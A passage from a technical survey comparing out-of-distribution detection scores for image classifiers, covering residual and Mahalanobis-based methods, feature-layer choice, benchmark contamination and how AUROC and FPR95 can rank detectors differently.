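Real class means aren't so regular, and MahaVar uses Mahalanobis distances, so the identity holds only roughly. Still, Kim and Yoon found that $\lVert P\hat h\rVert^2$ was higher on average for in-distribution images in all 22 combinations of network and data set with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Consistent with this, the variance term adds 1.2 points of AUROC on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on ViT-B, where the 1,000 class means can span all 768 dimensions and leave no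 residual.

The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets, averaged over these three networks.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 70.83 | 78.83 | 87.68 | 82.56 | 83.87 | 80.75 |
| KNN | 66.29 | 81.03 | 88.82 | 92.42 | 88.23 | 83.36 |
| ViM | 69.63 | 82.56 | 93.28 | 92.43 | 91.75 | 85.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.46 | 77.99 | 84.90 | 89.14 | 84.70 | 80.24 |
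| Normalised Mahalanobis | 71.50 | 85.56 | 95.69 | **93.15** | 92.83 | 87.75 |
| MahaVar | **73.02** | **86.92** | **96.82** | 93.14 | **93.33** | **88.64** |

The normalised score beats ViM on all five sets, including Textures, and MahaVar adds 0.9 points on average. The variance performs poorly alone, with an average AUROC of 59.9%.

The ResNet-50 result is the strongest evidence against needing the residual. MahaVar averages 88.2% on it, which implies about 87% for the normalised score. In OpenOOD's results for a ResNet-50, ViM averages 84.4% over the same five sets and plain Mahalanobis averages 66.7%. The residual figures from Gutbrod and colleagues average 59.5%. Kim and Yoon used torchvision weights, as OpenOOD did, though possibly not the same version. ASH and a similar method, SCALE, beat MahaVar on the ResNet-50, but ASH's average falls to about 23% on both transformers.

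On OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark, MahaVar averages 83.8%, the normalised score 82.8% and ViM 79.2%. On CIFAR-10, KNN leads with 91.8%, while MahaVar averages 91.1%, the normalised score 90.8% and ViM 90.1%.

Training with examples of unfamiliar images can also improve a residual. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fits one subspace to training features and another to features of auxiliary outliers. It fine-tunes the network at the same time, so that each group reconstructs well from its own subspace and badly from the other. The score is the reconstruction error in the training subspace minus the error in the outlier subspace. Since the method needs outlier images and changes the network, its results don't belong in a ranking of scores for a fixed classifier.

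### Computing cost

Wang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score took more than a thousand times as long to compute as the residual. Whitening the features once should close most of that gap.

With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, multiplying out $(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$ separately for each class takes about $1{,}000 \times 2{,}048^2$, or 4.2 billion, multiplications per image. That is roughly as many as a ResNet-50 needs to classify the image in the first place. But the score is an ordinary squared distance between whitened vectors. With $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}h$ and $m_k = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mu_k$,

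$$(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) = \lVert z - m_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,m_k^\top z + \lVert m_k\rVert^2 .$$

The $m_k$ and their lengths can be stored in advance. Whitening a new feature takes 4.2 million multiplications and the 1,000 inner products take another 2 million, for a total about 670 times smaller than before. With 1,048 leftover directions, the residual takes 2.1 million, about as many as the classifier's output layer. Mahalanobis should take about three times as many multiplications as the residual, and both add negligible computation to that of the network itself.

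Scaling features to length one adds almost no computation to the Mahalanobis score, and MahaVar reuses distances that the score has already computed. ReMaD needs even less computation because it whitens into fewer dimensions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu put its storage at 2 to 6 megabytes per data set for features with 512 to 768 dimensions.

A more lasting difference is that all the Mahalanobis scores need a class label for every training feature to estimate the means, whereas the residual can be fitted to unlabelled images.

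## Which layer should supply the features?

The penultimate layer is the safest default. Earlier layers can detect some far-shift images much better, but the best layer varies by test set. The usual way of combining layers does worse than the penultimate layer alone on all four OpenOOD benchmarks. Only one layer-by-layer comparison of residual and distance scores seems to exist, and it covers far shift on small convolutional networks.

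### What early and late layers encode

Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, middle layers to combinations such as parts of objects, and late layers to whole categories. The right layer for OOD detection should therefore depend on how an image differs from the training data. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in their strokes and contrast, which an early layer can detect. An unfamiliar breed of dog has the same edges and fur as familiar breeds, so only a late layer is likely to distinguish it from them.

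Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that hidden layers are sensitive to low-level changes. They measured how well scores from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 separated corrupted test images from clean ones. For brightness changes, the energy of the logits reached an AUROC of 56.5%, while the best hidden layer reached 83.0%. For Gaussian noise, the AUROCs were 84.4% and 99.7%, respectively.

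Because of this sensitivity, a detector built on such a layer may raise false alarms when a poor camera corrupts images of known classes, which are still in-distribution.

### Pooling a convolutional feature map

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map, a grid of activations for each of its channels. The last map of a ResNet-50 usually has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 100,352 numbers. A covariance matrix for vectors of that length would have about 10 billion entries, so feature scores need something shorter. Average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its mean:

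$$h_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} a_{c,i,j} .$$

A ResNet produces its penultimate feature by global average pooling. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applies the same pooling to earlier layers.

Averaging a channel's activations discards information about how concentrated they are. On an 8 × 8 grid, a channel with one activation of 6.4 and zeros elsewhere has the same mean, 0.1, as a channel with 0.1 everywhere, but their maxima are 6.4 and 0.1. *XOOD* (2022) therefore takes extreme values from each activation layer and computes a regularised Mahalanobis score on them. It reports an average FPR95 up to 50% lower than the best earlier method's. The improvement can't be attributed to the pooling alone, because the method also uses many layers.

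Pooling can also distort a comparison between layers. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* that the Mahalanobis score varied significantly with the amount of pooling, and they reported the best results they could obtain. A layer may have a low AUROC only because the amount of pooling was wrong for it.

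### Class token, patches and the last normalisation

On ViT-B/16, the usual feature is the class token, because it is the output layer's only input. The patch vectors from the last block have no effect on the logits, so training does little to make them useful, although averaging them would keep more information about the whole image. Nobody seems to have compared the two choices for residual or Mahalanobis scores on the same network.

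The choice of feature also limits which residual one can compute. Wang and colleagues place the origin where all logits are zero, a point that exists only in the space the output layer acts on. For averaged patches or features from an earlier layer, the natural substitute is the PCA error, which uses the mean of the training features as the origin.

Another choice is whether to take the class token before or after the last normalisation. Doubling every coordinate of the token before this step doesn't change the result, so a score computed afterwards can't depend on the token's original length. If OOD images tend to produce unusually short or long tokens, only a score computed before the normalisation can use that difference.

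*OODformer* (2021) computes the Mahalanobis score on the class token after layer normalisation, on the grounds that this step makes the features normally distributed. That reason is doubtful, because layer normalisation standardises the coordinates within each image's vector, which does not make the vectors of different images follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, if a network produced only two distinct vectors before the step, there would be at most two afterwards, and their distribution could not be Gaussian.

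This normalisation step also does not replace the scaling to length one in *Mahalanobis++*, because the learned constants that follow it can make lengths differ again. On Swin, averaging over positions can also change the lengths. The average of two identical vectors of length one has length one, but the average of two at right angles has length 0.71. An image whose regions all look alike should therefore tend to get a longer feature vector than a varied one.

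### The multi-layer Mahalanobis score on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a single-layer Mahalanobis score, which uses the penultimate feature, and a multi-layer one. The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| In-distribution set | Near, single layer | Near, multi-layer | Far, single layer | Far, multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | **84.20** | 60.43 | **89.72** | 73.90 |
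| CIFAR-100 | **58.69** | 46.31 | **69.39** | 66.00 |
| ImageNet-200 | **61.93** | 54.32 | **74.72** | 69.27 |
| ImageNet-1K | **55.44** | 49.67 | **74.25** | 67.52 |

Adding layers lowers AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 24 points. Under near shift, the multi-layer score performs close to chance on three of the four sets.

Wang and colleagues found the same with BiT on ImageNet-1K. Over their four OOD sets, the Mahalanobis score averaged 56% when it included lower-level features and 86.6% with the penultimate feature alone, while the softmax probability averaged 77.3%. They therefore used only the penultimate feature in their main tests.

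### How the multi-layer score weights its layers

Lee and colleagues introduced the multi-layer score, and in their tests it did very well. The method computes a Mahalanobis score $M_\ell(x)$ at the end of each block $\ell$, with separate class means and a separate shared covariance for each. The final score is a weighted sum,

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, M_\ell(x) .$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression trained to separate in-distribution from OOD images. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD set, the weighted sum raised AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4%. Slightly perturbing the image before scoring gave 98.3% by itself, and both steps together gave 99.1%.

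Lee and colleagues trained the logistic regression on images from the same OOD set they tested on, using a validation set of 1,000 images for each pair of data sets. The detector could therefore learn which layers separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 before being tested on other SVHN images, an advantage it would not have in real use.

They also tried tuning on adversarial versions of in-distribution images instead of OOD images. The next table shows the effect on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

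| OOD set | Softmax probability | Multi-layer, tuned on the OOD set | Multi-layer, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| LSUN | 75.8 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

The score loses 10 to 16 points but still beats the softmax probability. The layer weights may not account for the whole loss, because the size of the image perturbation was also tuned. On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, the loss was sometimes negligible. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and LSUN as the OOD set, for example, AUROC fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

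Poorly chosen weights can make a combined score much worse than the score from a single layer. Suppose one layer's score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the group averages are 2 apart. This layer alone gives an AUROC of 92%. If a second layer's Gaussian score has the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 5, combining the two with equal weights lowers AUROC to 61%. Giving the second layer a weight of zero would restore the 92%.

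The OpenOOD paper does not give the weights it used, so it isn't clear how much they explain the poor results. The code might also have contributed. In February 2024, a user asked on OpenOOD's public issue tracker about the number of layers in the multi-layer Mahalanobis code.

The results for individual test sets are better evidence that some hidden layers are useful. On CIFAR-10, the multi-layer score averages 73.9% on far shift, but Guglielmo and Masana report results ranging from an almost perfect 99.2% on the handwritten digits of MNIST to an almost useless 52.5% on Textures, with 77.4% on SVHN and 66.6% on Places365. The energy of the logits reaches only 94.3% on MNIST.

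Guglielmo and Masana suggest another reason for the failures: features in hidden layers don't follow the Gaussian distributions the score assumes. If so, a different score at the same layer might work.

### Residual and distance scores at each layer

Ndiour and colleagues make the most direct comparison. They computed the Mahalanobis score, the PCA error and the kernel PCA error on features from each of three or four evenly spaced layers in three small ResNets. They fitted a separate subspace for each class, so their PCA error uses class labels, unlike the residual of Wang and colleagues.

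The table gives AUROCs for the OOD sets other than LSUN, with the best of the three scores in each row in bold. The layers run from nearest the output to nearest the input.

| Training set, OOD set | Layer | Mahalanobis | PCA error | Kernel PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | last | 73.6 | **76.8** | 75.8 |
| | late middle | 75.0 | **79.3** | 75.9 |
| | early middle | 91.2 | 93.2 | **95.8** |
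| | earliest | 91.5 | 93.1 | **93.4** |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | last | 95.2 | **96.7** | 93.9 |
| | middle | 86.4 | 48.5 | **92.4** |
| | earliest | 94.6 | 77.2 | **98.5** |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | last | 92.3 | **96.0** | 95.6 |
| | middle | 90.4 | 94.2 | **94.7** |
| | earliest | **94.2** | 85.2 | 93.7 |

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, moving from the last layer to an earlier one raises all three scores by 16 to 20 points, while the scores at any one layer differ by at most 5 points. The softmax probability reaches 74.3% on this pair, about the same as the last-layer scores.

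The ranking of the scores also changes with depth. At the last layer, the PCA error beats the Mahalanobis score in all six pairs, including the three with LSUN, but at the earliest layer it loses in five of the six. Testing both scores only on penultimate features would therefore give the wrong ranking for early ones.

The kernel PCA results explain part of the reversal. Kernel PCA beats ordinary PCA in five of the six pairs at the earliest layer and in none at the last. In a shorter account, *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) attribute this to the shape of the features. Penultimate features are close to Gaussian, so a flat subspace describes them well, but earlier features may lie on a curved surface.

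The number of directions left outside the PCA subspace may also matter. In the CIFAR-10 network, 29 directions hold 99.5% of the variance of the 512-dimensional last-layer features, while the middle layer needs 239 of its 256 directions to reach the same share. That leaves only 17 directions in which an OOD feature could show a residual, which might be why the PCA error falls to 48.5% at that layer. Ndiour and colleagues tuned the share of variance they kept, so the number of leftover directions in their tests may have differed.

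The middle layer of this network also gives poor results with other scores. Against LSUN, the Mahalanobis score reaches 72.5% and kernel PCA 87.0%, while the softmax probability reaches 94.0%. At the earliest layer, both feature scores are close to 99%. Detection therefore doesn't improve or decline steadily with depth, and a good result at one layer is weak evidence of a good result at the next.

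Ndiour and colleagues were more careful with OOD images than Lee and colleagues, setting the subspace size and kernel width on Tiny ImageNet, which they did not use for testing. However, their LSUN images were the resized kind that OpenOOD excludes. One would expect resizing artefacts to show especially in early layers, so the LSUN results are weak evidence for using those layers, though the SVHN results don't have this problem.

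For CIFAR-100, the 2022 paper repeats the 2020 figures but omits the last layer and renumbers the rest. This could mislead a reader who uses only that paper, because the layer it labels as outermost is the late middle layer in the table above.

None of these pairs is a near shift, and none of the networks is a transformer or an ImageNet classifier. No study seems to compare residual and distance scores layer by layer on OpenOOD or any other common benchmark. Most subspace methods still use the penultimate feature, including the one Shen and colleagues published in November 2026.

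### The best hidden layer, chosen with hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana did use OpenOOD's data sets, on both convolutional networks and a transformer, but they did not compute a residual or distance score from the features of any individual layer. They applied the energy formula to the activations of a hidden layer,

$$E_\ell(x) = -T\log\sum_i e^{a_{\ell,i}(x)/T},$$

which gives the most weight to the largest activations. They then reported whichever hidden layer worked best on the test images. The table shows the AUROC of ordinary energy, from the logits, followed by that of the best hidden layer.

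| Network | Shift | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | near | 87.6 → 90.3 | 80.9 → 71.6 | 82.5 → 86.7 | 75.9 → 79.0 |
| ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | far | 91.2 → 96.0 | 79.8 → 86.1 | 90.9 → 76.1 | 89.5 → 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | near | 97.4 → 87.4 | 87.5 → 84.2 | 75.0 → 78.8 | 65.2 → 85.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | far | 98.9 → 99.7 | 86.9 → 99.8 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 81.7 → 94.5 |
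| ViT-B/16 | near | 90.9 → 79.4 | 88.8 → 81.4 | 69.7 → 62.2 | 62.9 → 74.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | far | 93.9 → 96.1 | 87.2 → 98.0 | 83.5 → 81.4 | 78.7 → 88.4 |

The best hidden layer outperforms the logits in 10 of 12 far-shift cases but only 6 of 12 near-shift cases, including just one of the four on the ViT. This fits the idea that early and middle layers respond to low-level appearance, which mostly doesn't differ between near-shift and in-distribution images.

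These figures are upper limits, because nobody can pick the best layer for a test set in advance. At some layers, OOD images had lower energy than in-distribution ones, so Guglielmo and Masana reversed the sign of the score, which also requires knowing which images are OOD. Even with both advantages, the best hidden layer of the ResNet-50 reaches 89.8% on far shift, below the 92.7% for ViM and 95.7% for ASH in OpenOOD's results.

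The advantage disappeared without hindsight. Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies of all layers into one vector per image and scored that vector in three ways. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the three, with 85.1% on near shift and 89.0% on far shift, but the logits alone reached 87.6% and 91.2%. A Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors beat the logits on MNIST, SVHN and Textures but reached only 63.7% on Places365.

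Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, are less optimistic about single hidden layers. They tested several kinds of pretrained network, mostly transformers, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD sets. Most networks did best with features from the final layer or one near it, and early layers generally did badly. The exceptions, such as layer 3 of the self-supervised DINOv2, were rare and depended on the network.

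Their method puts early layers at a disadvantage, though. They passed each hidden feature through the network's final classification or projection layer and used the resulting confidence as the score. That final layer was trained on the last feature, so its confidence may mean little for an early one. A residual or Mahalanobis score fitted to each layer's own training features would avoid this problem. Testing both scores at every block of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, on OpenOOD's near and far sets, would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

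### Choosing a layer without the test images

Meza De la Jara and colleagues propose a rule that needs no OOD images. It averages the confidence scores from several layers, always including the last, and chooses the combination from the spread of its scores on unlabelled in-distribution images. For each combination, the method sorts the scores into a histogram with shares $p_b$ and computes the entropy

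$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b .$$

It keeps the combination with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that tightly grouped in-distribution scores leave more room to separate OOD ones.

On a CLIP ViT-B/16 used without fine-tuning, the rule lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures, which accounts for about two-thirds of the net gain, but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN. Combining layers barely helped on ordinary supervised ViTs. Meza De la Jara and colleagues link this to the early layers of a supervised ViT, which give nearly uniform class probabilities, whereas CLIP's layers hold varied information yet often assign the highest probability to the same class.

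Low entropy is an imperfect guide, because a score that is the same for every image has the lowest possible entropy and detects nothing. Averaging the final layer's score with a constant halves its spread. With fixed-width histogram bins, this lowers the entropy without changing how the images are ranked.

A stand-in OOD set is a more direct test for residual and distance scores. It should share no classes with the images used for the final evaluation. More than one set is needed, because held-out classes resemble a near shift and will probably favour late layers, while digits or noise will favour early ones. If no layer does well on all the stand-ins, the penultimate layer is still the sensible choice for near shift, where hidden layers have performed worst.

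A detector can also use several layers without summing their scores. Each layer gets its own threshold, set on held-out in-distribution images, and the detector flags an input if any layer's score exceeds its threshold. With four layers that each accept 98.75% of in-distribution images, the false-alarm rate on similar images is at most 5%, since 4 × 1.25% = 5%. Noise in one layer's score then can't mask the signal in another's, but each layer needs a higher threshold than it would if used alone. This works well when one layer separates the OOD images almost perfectly, as with MNIST, but poorly for near-shift images that no layer separates well.

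## Do the rankings survive cleaner tests, other metrics and other kinds of data?

The contrast between near and far shift holds on cleaner test images. When the OOD images contain no ImageNet objects, ViM still beats the softmax probability on Textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist and loses to it on SSB-hard, on two convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The choice of metric can change a ranking more, because one detector can beat another on AUROC and lose to it on FPR95. There is little evidence about residual scores on data other than ordinary photographs.

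### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each common OOD set for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. They did not count unclear cases. The last column of the table gives the highest AUROC a detector can reach if it correctly scores these images like any other in-distribution image.

| OOD set | Images with an ImageNet object | Highest AUROC |
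|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2 |
| Textures without four categories | 20.0% | 90.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 98.8 |

The ceiling follows from the definition of AUROC. If a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really in-distribution, and the detector ranks them like ordinary in-distribution images, they contribute an AUROC of 50%. With an AUROC of $A$ on the remaining images, the measured value is

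$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}c .$$

For SSB-hard, even $A = 100\%$ gives only 79.2%. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-shift average for ImageNet, so near shift looks hard partly because two-fifths of SSB-hard's images aren't OOD.

Some of the contamination is a labelling mistake. For example, Places has a hayfield category even though ImageNet has a class for hay. Wang and colleagues had already removed four Textures categories for this reason, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", and the fourth row describes their version. Other objects appear by accident, such as the zebra in a picture filed under "striped".

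The accidental cases are more debatable. One image shows a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct rejection. This scoring is clearly unfair if the ViT is meant to classify everything in the picture. But a user who wants to sort animals would want the bat flagged and would consider the ViT's answer wrong.

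### Texture close-ups of known objects

The residual's best results come from Textures and ImageNet-O, both about one-fifth contaminated. On Textures with BiT, Wang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 97.7% for the residual and 98.9% for ViM, far above the 90% ceiling expected from contamination. Both scores must therefore be flagging many of the images that contain known objects. Even if the residual ranked every truly unknown texture above every ImageNet image, its AUROC on the contaminated fifth would have to be about 88% to reach 97.7% overall.

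The results of Bitterwolf and colleagues allow a direct count. Cleaning removed 112 of their 400 Textures images, 99 with a known object and 13 unclear. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, their percentages for a BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21K imply the following:

| Score | Accepted, of the 112 removed images | Accepted, of the 288 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 95 | 196 |
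| KNN | 31 | 14 |
| Mahalanobis | 20 | 6 |
| ViM | 16 | 6 |

An ideal detector would accept nearly all of the first group and none of the second. The softmax probability accepts most of both groups, while ViM rejects most of both. So on this network ViM seems to detect unusual kinds of pictures, whether or not the object is known. Rejecting a close-up of zebra stripes is defensible, since it looks unlike most ImageNet photographs of zebras, but the benchmark is supposed to test whether the object is known. On a pretrained ViT-B, ViM accepts 61 of the same 112 images and 35 of the clean ones, so it comes closer to recognising the objects.

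### What changes after cleaning

Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors, since every good detector accepts the known objects and each acceptance counts as an error. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on a ViT, cleaning Places lowers the FPR95 of the softmax probability from 59.5% to 39.9% and that of the Mahalanobis score from 58.3% to 32.0%, so the Mahalanobis lead grows from about one point to about eight. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, 57% of which contain known classes, the lead grows from 17 to 24 points.

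Whether the families change order is more important here. The next table gives FPR95 on cleaned images for two convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Lower is better, and the best score for each network is in bold.

| Network | Score | Textures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Softmax probability | 71.9 | 96.8 | 72.8 | 59.8 | **88.9** |
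| BiT | Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 67.6 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 90.4 |
| BiT | KNN | 9.4 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 79.9 | 96.2 |
| BiT | ViM | **3.5** | **62.8** | **42.4** | **53.5** | 91.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Softmax probability | 47.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 44.4 | **71.2** |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Mahalanobis | **29.5** | **73.8** | **31.0** | **17.0** | 74.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | KNN | 32.6 | 79.3 | 39.9 | 34.5 | 79.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ViM | 37.5 | 79.0 | 38.3 | 32.4 | 85.1 |

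Contamination does not explain ViM's large lead on Textures with BiT or its weakness on SSB-hard. On the cleaned SSB-hard images, all three feature scores do worse than the softmax probability with both networks. Only 208 images remain after cleaning, so each percentage has a standard error of two to three points. The gap between ViM and the softmax probability is therefore too small to mean much on BiT, but the 14-point gap on EfficientNetV2-M is large enough to be meaningful. ViM also does worse than the softmax probability on SSB-hard with a ConvNeXt-B (77.4% against 72.6%) and an EfficientNet-B7 (84.6% against 73.1%).

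Pretraining can undo the weakness. On the BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM accepts 57.7% of the cleaned SSB-hard images and the softmax probability 76.0%.

None of these tests includes the residual alone. Contamination is still a poor explanation for the residual's AUROC of 42.1% on SSB-hard, which Gutbrod and colleagues measured on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. Known objects that score like ordinary ImageNet images move any AUROC towards 50%, so they can't bring it below 50%. If the known objects in SSB-hard do score that way, the residual's AUROC on the truly unknown images is even lower, about 36%.

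### Test sets with a single theme

A clean test set can still be too narrow. Textures contains only a few dozen kinds of pattern, and the iNaturalist set contains only plants, from 110 species. Wang and colleagues warned that narrow sets are easy to exploit, citing the gap between the best of nine scores and the average. On BiT, this gap was largest for ImageNet-O and Textures.

The raw gap isn't an ideal measure, since a hard test set leaves more room for one score to pull ahead. Dividing the gap by the distance from the average to 100% corrects for this:

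| OOD set, BiT | Average AUROC | Best AUROC | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 85.9 | 91.5 | 40% |
| iNaturalist | 86.9 | 93.0 | 46% |
| ImageNet-O | 69.5 | 83.9 | 47% |
| Textures | 88.4 | 98.9 | 91% |

By this measure ImageNet-O is unremarkable and Textures stands out much more. The warning applies fully to the residual, because on BiT only the residual, the Mahalanobis score and ViM come close to solving Textures. It applies less to transformers, because on ViT-B/16 the best score removes about 40% of the average shortfall on Textures, no more than BiT's best score does on OpenImage-O.

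OpenImage-O is the best single set for judging a residual on ImageNet. It is fairly clean, and no one theme dominates because Wang and colleagues drew it from Flickr photographs without a list of tags. They also showed that its images resemble a wider range of ImageNet classes than those of the other three sets. It does have one bias, because people compared each image only with the ten classes that a classifier ranked most likely, to keep labelling manageable. An image of a known object could therefore remain in the set if the classifier missed the object.

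### AUROC and FPR95 can name different winners

On DeiT, the residual has a better AUROC than the softmax probability but a worse FPR95, both on average and on each of the four test sets. The table gives the FPR95 for each set from Wang and colleagues, followed by the two averages.

| Score, DeiT | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
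| Softmax probability | **62.0** | **64.5** | **52.0** | 87.2 | **66.4** | 79.5 |
| Energy | 67.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | **82.8** | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| Residual | 69.2 | 77.8 | 58.3 | 91.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5 | 77.3 | 58.7 | 90.3 | 73.2 | 85.0 |
| ViM | 64.6 | 73.0 | 52.8 | 89.4 | 70.0 | **85.3** |

Energy has a better FPR95 than the residual, even though its AUROC is 11 points lower. ViM has the best AUROC, but its FPR95 is worse than the softmax probability's on all four sets.

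The two measures use different parts of the same curve. Let $F(a)$ be the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts a share $a$ of in-distribution images. Then

$$\text{FPR95} = F(0.95), \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1 - \int_0^1 F(a)\,da .$$

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of in-distribution images. FPR95 uses a single threshold, set by the highest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images.

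A simple model reproduces the DeiT result almost exactly. Let in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Set $m = 1.2$ for both detectors, with $s = 0.68$ for the residual and $s = 1.05$ for the softmax probability.

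| Quantity in the model | Residual | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| OOD accepted when 80% of in-distribution images pass | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| OOD accepted when 95% of in-distribution images pass | 74.4 | 66.4 |
| In-distribution images rejected when 95% of OOD is caught | 46.8 | 70.1 |

The average OOD image stands out equally under both scores, which differ only in spread. The residual's OOD scores cluster above most in-distribution scores, which helps AUROC, but below the 95% threshold of 1.645, which hurts FPR95. The softmax probability spreads the OOD images more widely, so more of them clear the threshold, but more also score like in-distribution images. The curves cross where 88.5% of in-distribution images pass, so the residual is the better choice if the user can tolerate a false-alarm rate above 11.5%. Below that rate, the softmax probability is better.

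The last row uses Zhang and colleagues' definition of FPR95, under which the residual would be better by 23 points, with the same scores on the same images. So two papers can report "FPR95" for the same pair of detectors and rank them differently without an error in either.

Real scores are not normally distributed, and the model shows only that a difference in spread is enough. Histograms of the residual on DeiT would show whether a few ImageNet images with very large residuals raise the threshold. If they do, those images would be worth inspecting, since some may be mislabelled or odd.

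The residual and the softmax probability reverse order on only one of the six networks, DeiT. On Swin, energy has a lower FPR95 than the residual (35.1% against 37.4%), although its AUROC is five points lower.

### Near and far as groups

Sorting ImageNet's OOD sets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them is reasonable for a general benchmark, but awkward for comparing families of detectors, because the groups depend on which detectors were used. For example, grouping the sets by the residual score's results on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 would put iNaturalist with the near sets.

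Zhang and colleagues observe that near-shift and far-shift AUROCs rise roughly together across methods on ImageNet-1K. ViM is an exception. Of the 19 scores they ran on the ResNet-50 without retraining it, ViM ranks third on far shift and fourteenth on near shift. Its overall rank therefore depends mostly on how many near-shift and far-shift datasets the benchmark includes.

OpenOOD's tuning on OOD validation images probably matters little here, since the leading scores on ImageNet kept their lead without it. Wang and colleagues raise the related but less discussed problem that a method whose settings were fitted to the ImageNet validation images will look better than it is if the same images are also used as the in-distribution test set.

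### Which differences exceed the noise?

For the three smaller in-distribution sets, Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations over their three training runs. If two scores have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$. This estimate ignores any correlation from computing both scores on the same three networks, which could make the true error larger or smaller.

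| Comparison, AUROC | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ViM below softmax probability, ImageNet-200 near | 4.66 | 0.14 |
| ViM below softmax probability, CIFAR-100 near | 5.29 | 0.10 |
| ViM above energy, CIFAR-10 far | 2.27 | 0.55 |
| ViM above energy, CIFAR-100 far | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| ViM above energy, ImageNet-200 far | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Relative Mahalanobis above KNN, CIFAR-100 far | 0.52 | 0.26 |

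ViM trails on near shift by far too much for noise to explain. The gain from adding a residual to energy on far shift is fairly reliable on the two CIFAR sets. That gain is doubtful on ImageNet-200, because a difference of two and a half standard errors can easily arise by chance with only three runs. The relative Mahalanobis score and KNN are effectively tied on CIFAR-100 far shift.

Some scores vary much more between runs than others. On CIFAR-10 near shift, the plain Mahalanobis score has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.2 for KNN. With only one trained network, the Mahalanobis score could rank almost anywhere in the middle of the table.

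The ImageNet-1K results have no error bars because they come from a single ResNet-50. With tens of thousands of test images, the sampling error is small, so the figures are precise for that network. They are much weaker evidence about ResNet-50s in general, because the ranking varies strongly with the training recipe.

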